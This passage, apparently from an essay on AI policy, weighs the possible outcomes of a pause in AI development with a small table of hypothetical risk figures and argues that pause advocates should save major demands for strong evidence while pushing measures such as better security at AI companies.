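| Companies use the time to improve safety, and the chance falls to 9% | 80 million lives saved |
| The same work resumes a year later, and the chance stays at 10% | No lives saved, $1 trillion lost |
| A less careful developer takes the lead, and the chance rises to 11% | 80 million lives lost |

Someone who believes the danger is enormous needs better evidence about the remedy, because a mistake in either direction would do so much harm. A campaigner's case for a pause may be flawed, just as a company's case for going ahead may be. Repeated pauses may also become harder to obtain, since people tend to respond less after false alarms. An advocate who expects to ask for several should save the most demanding request for when the evidence is strongest, and in the meantime ask for measures that would be useful even if the alarm were false. Better security at AI companies is one such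 measure, because it also protects against ordinary thieves.
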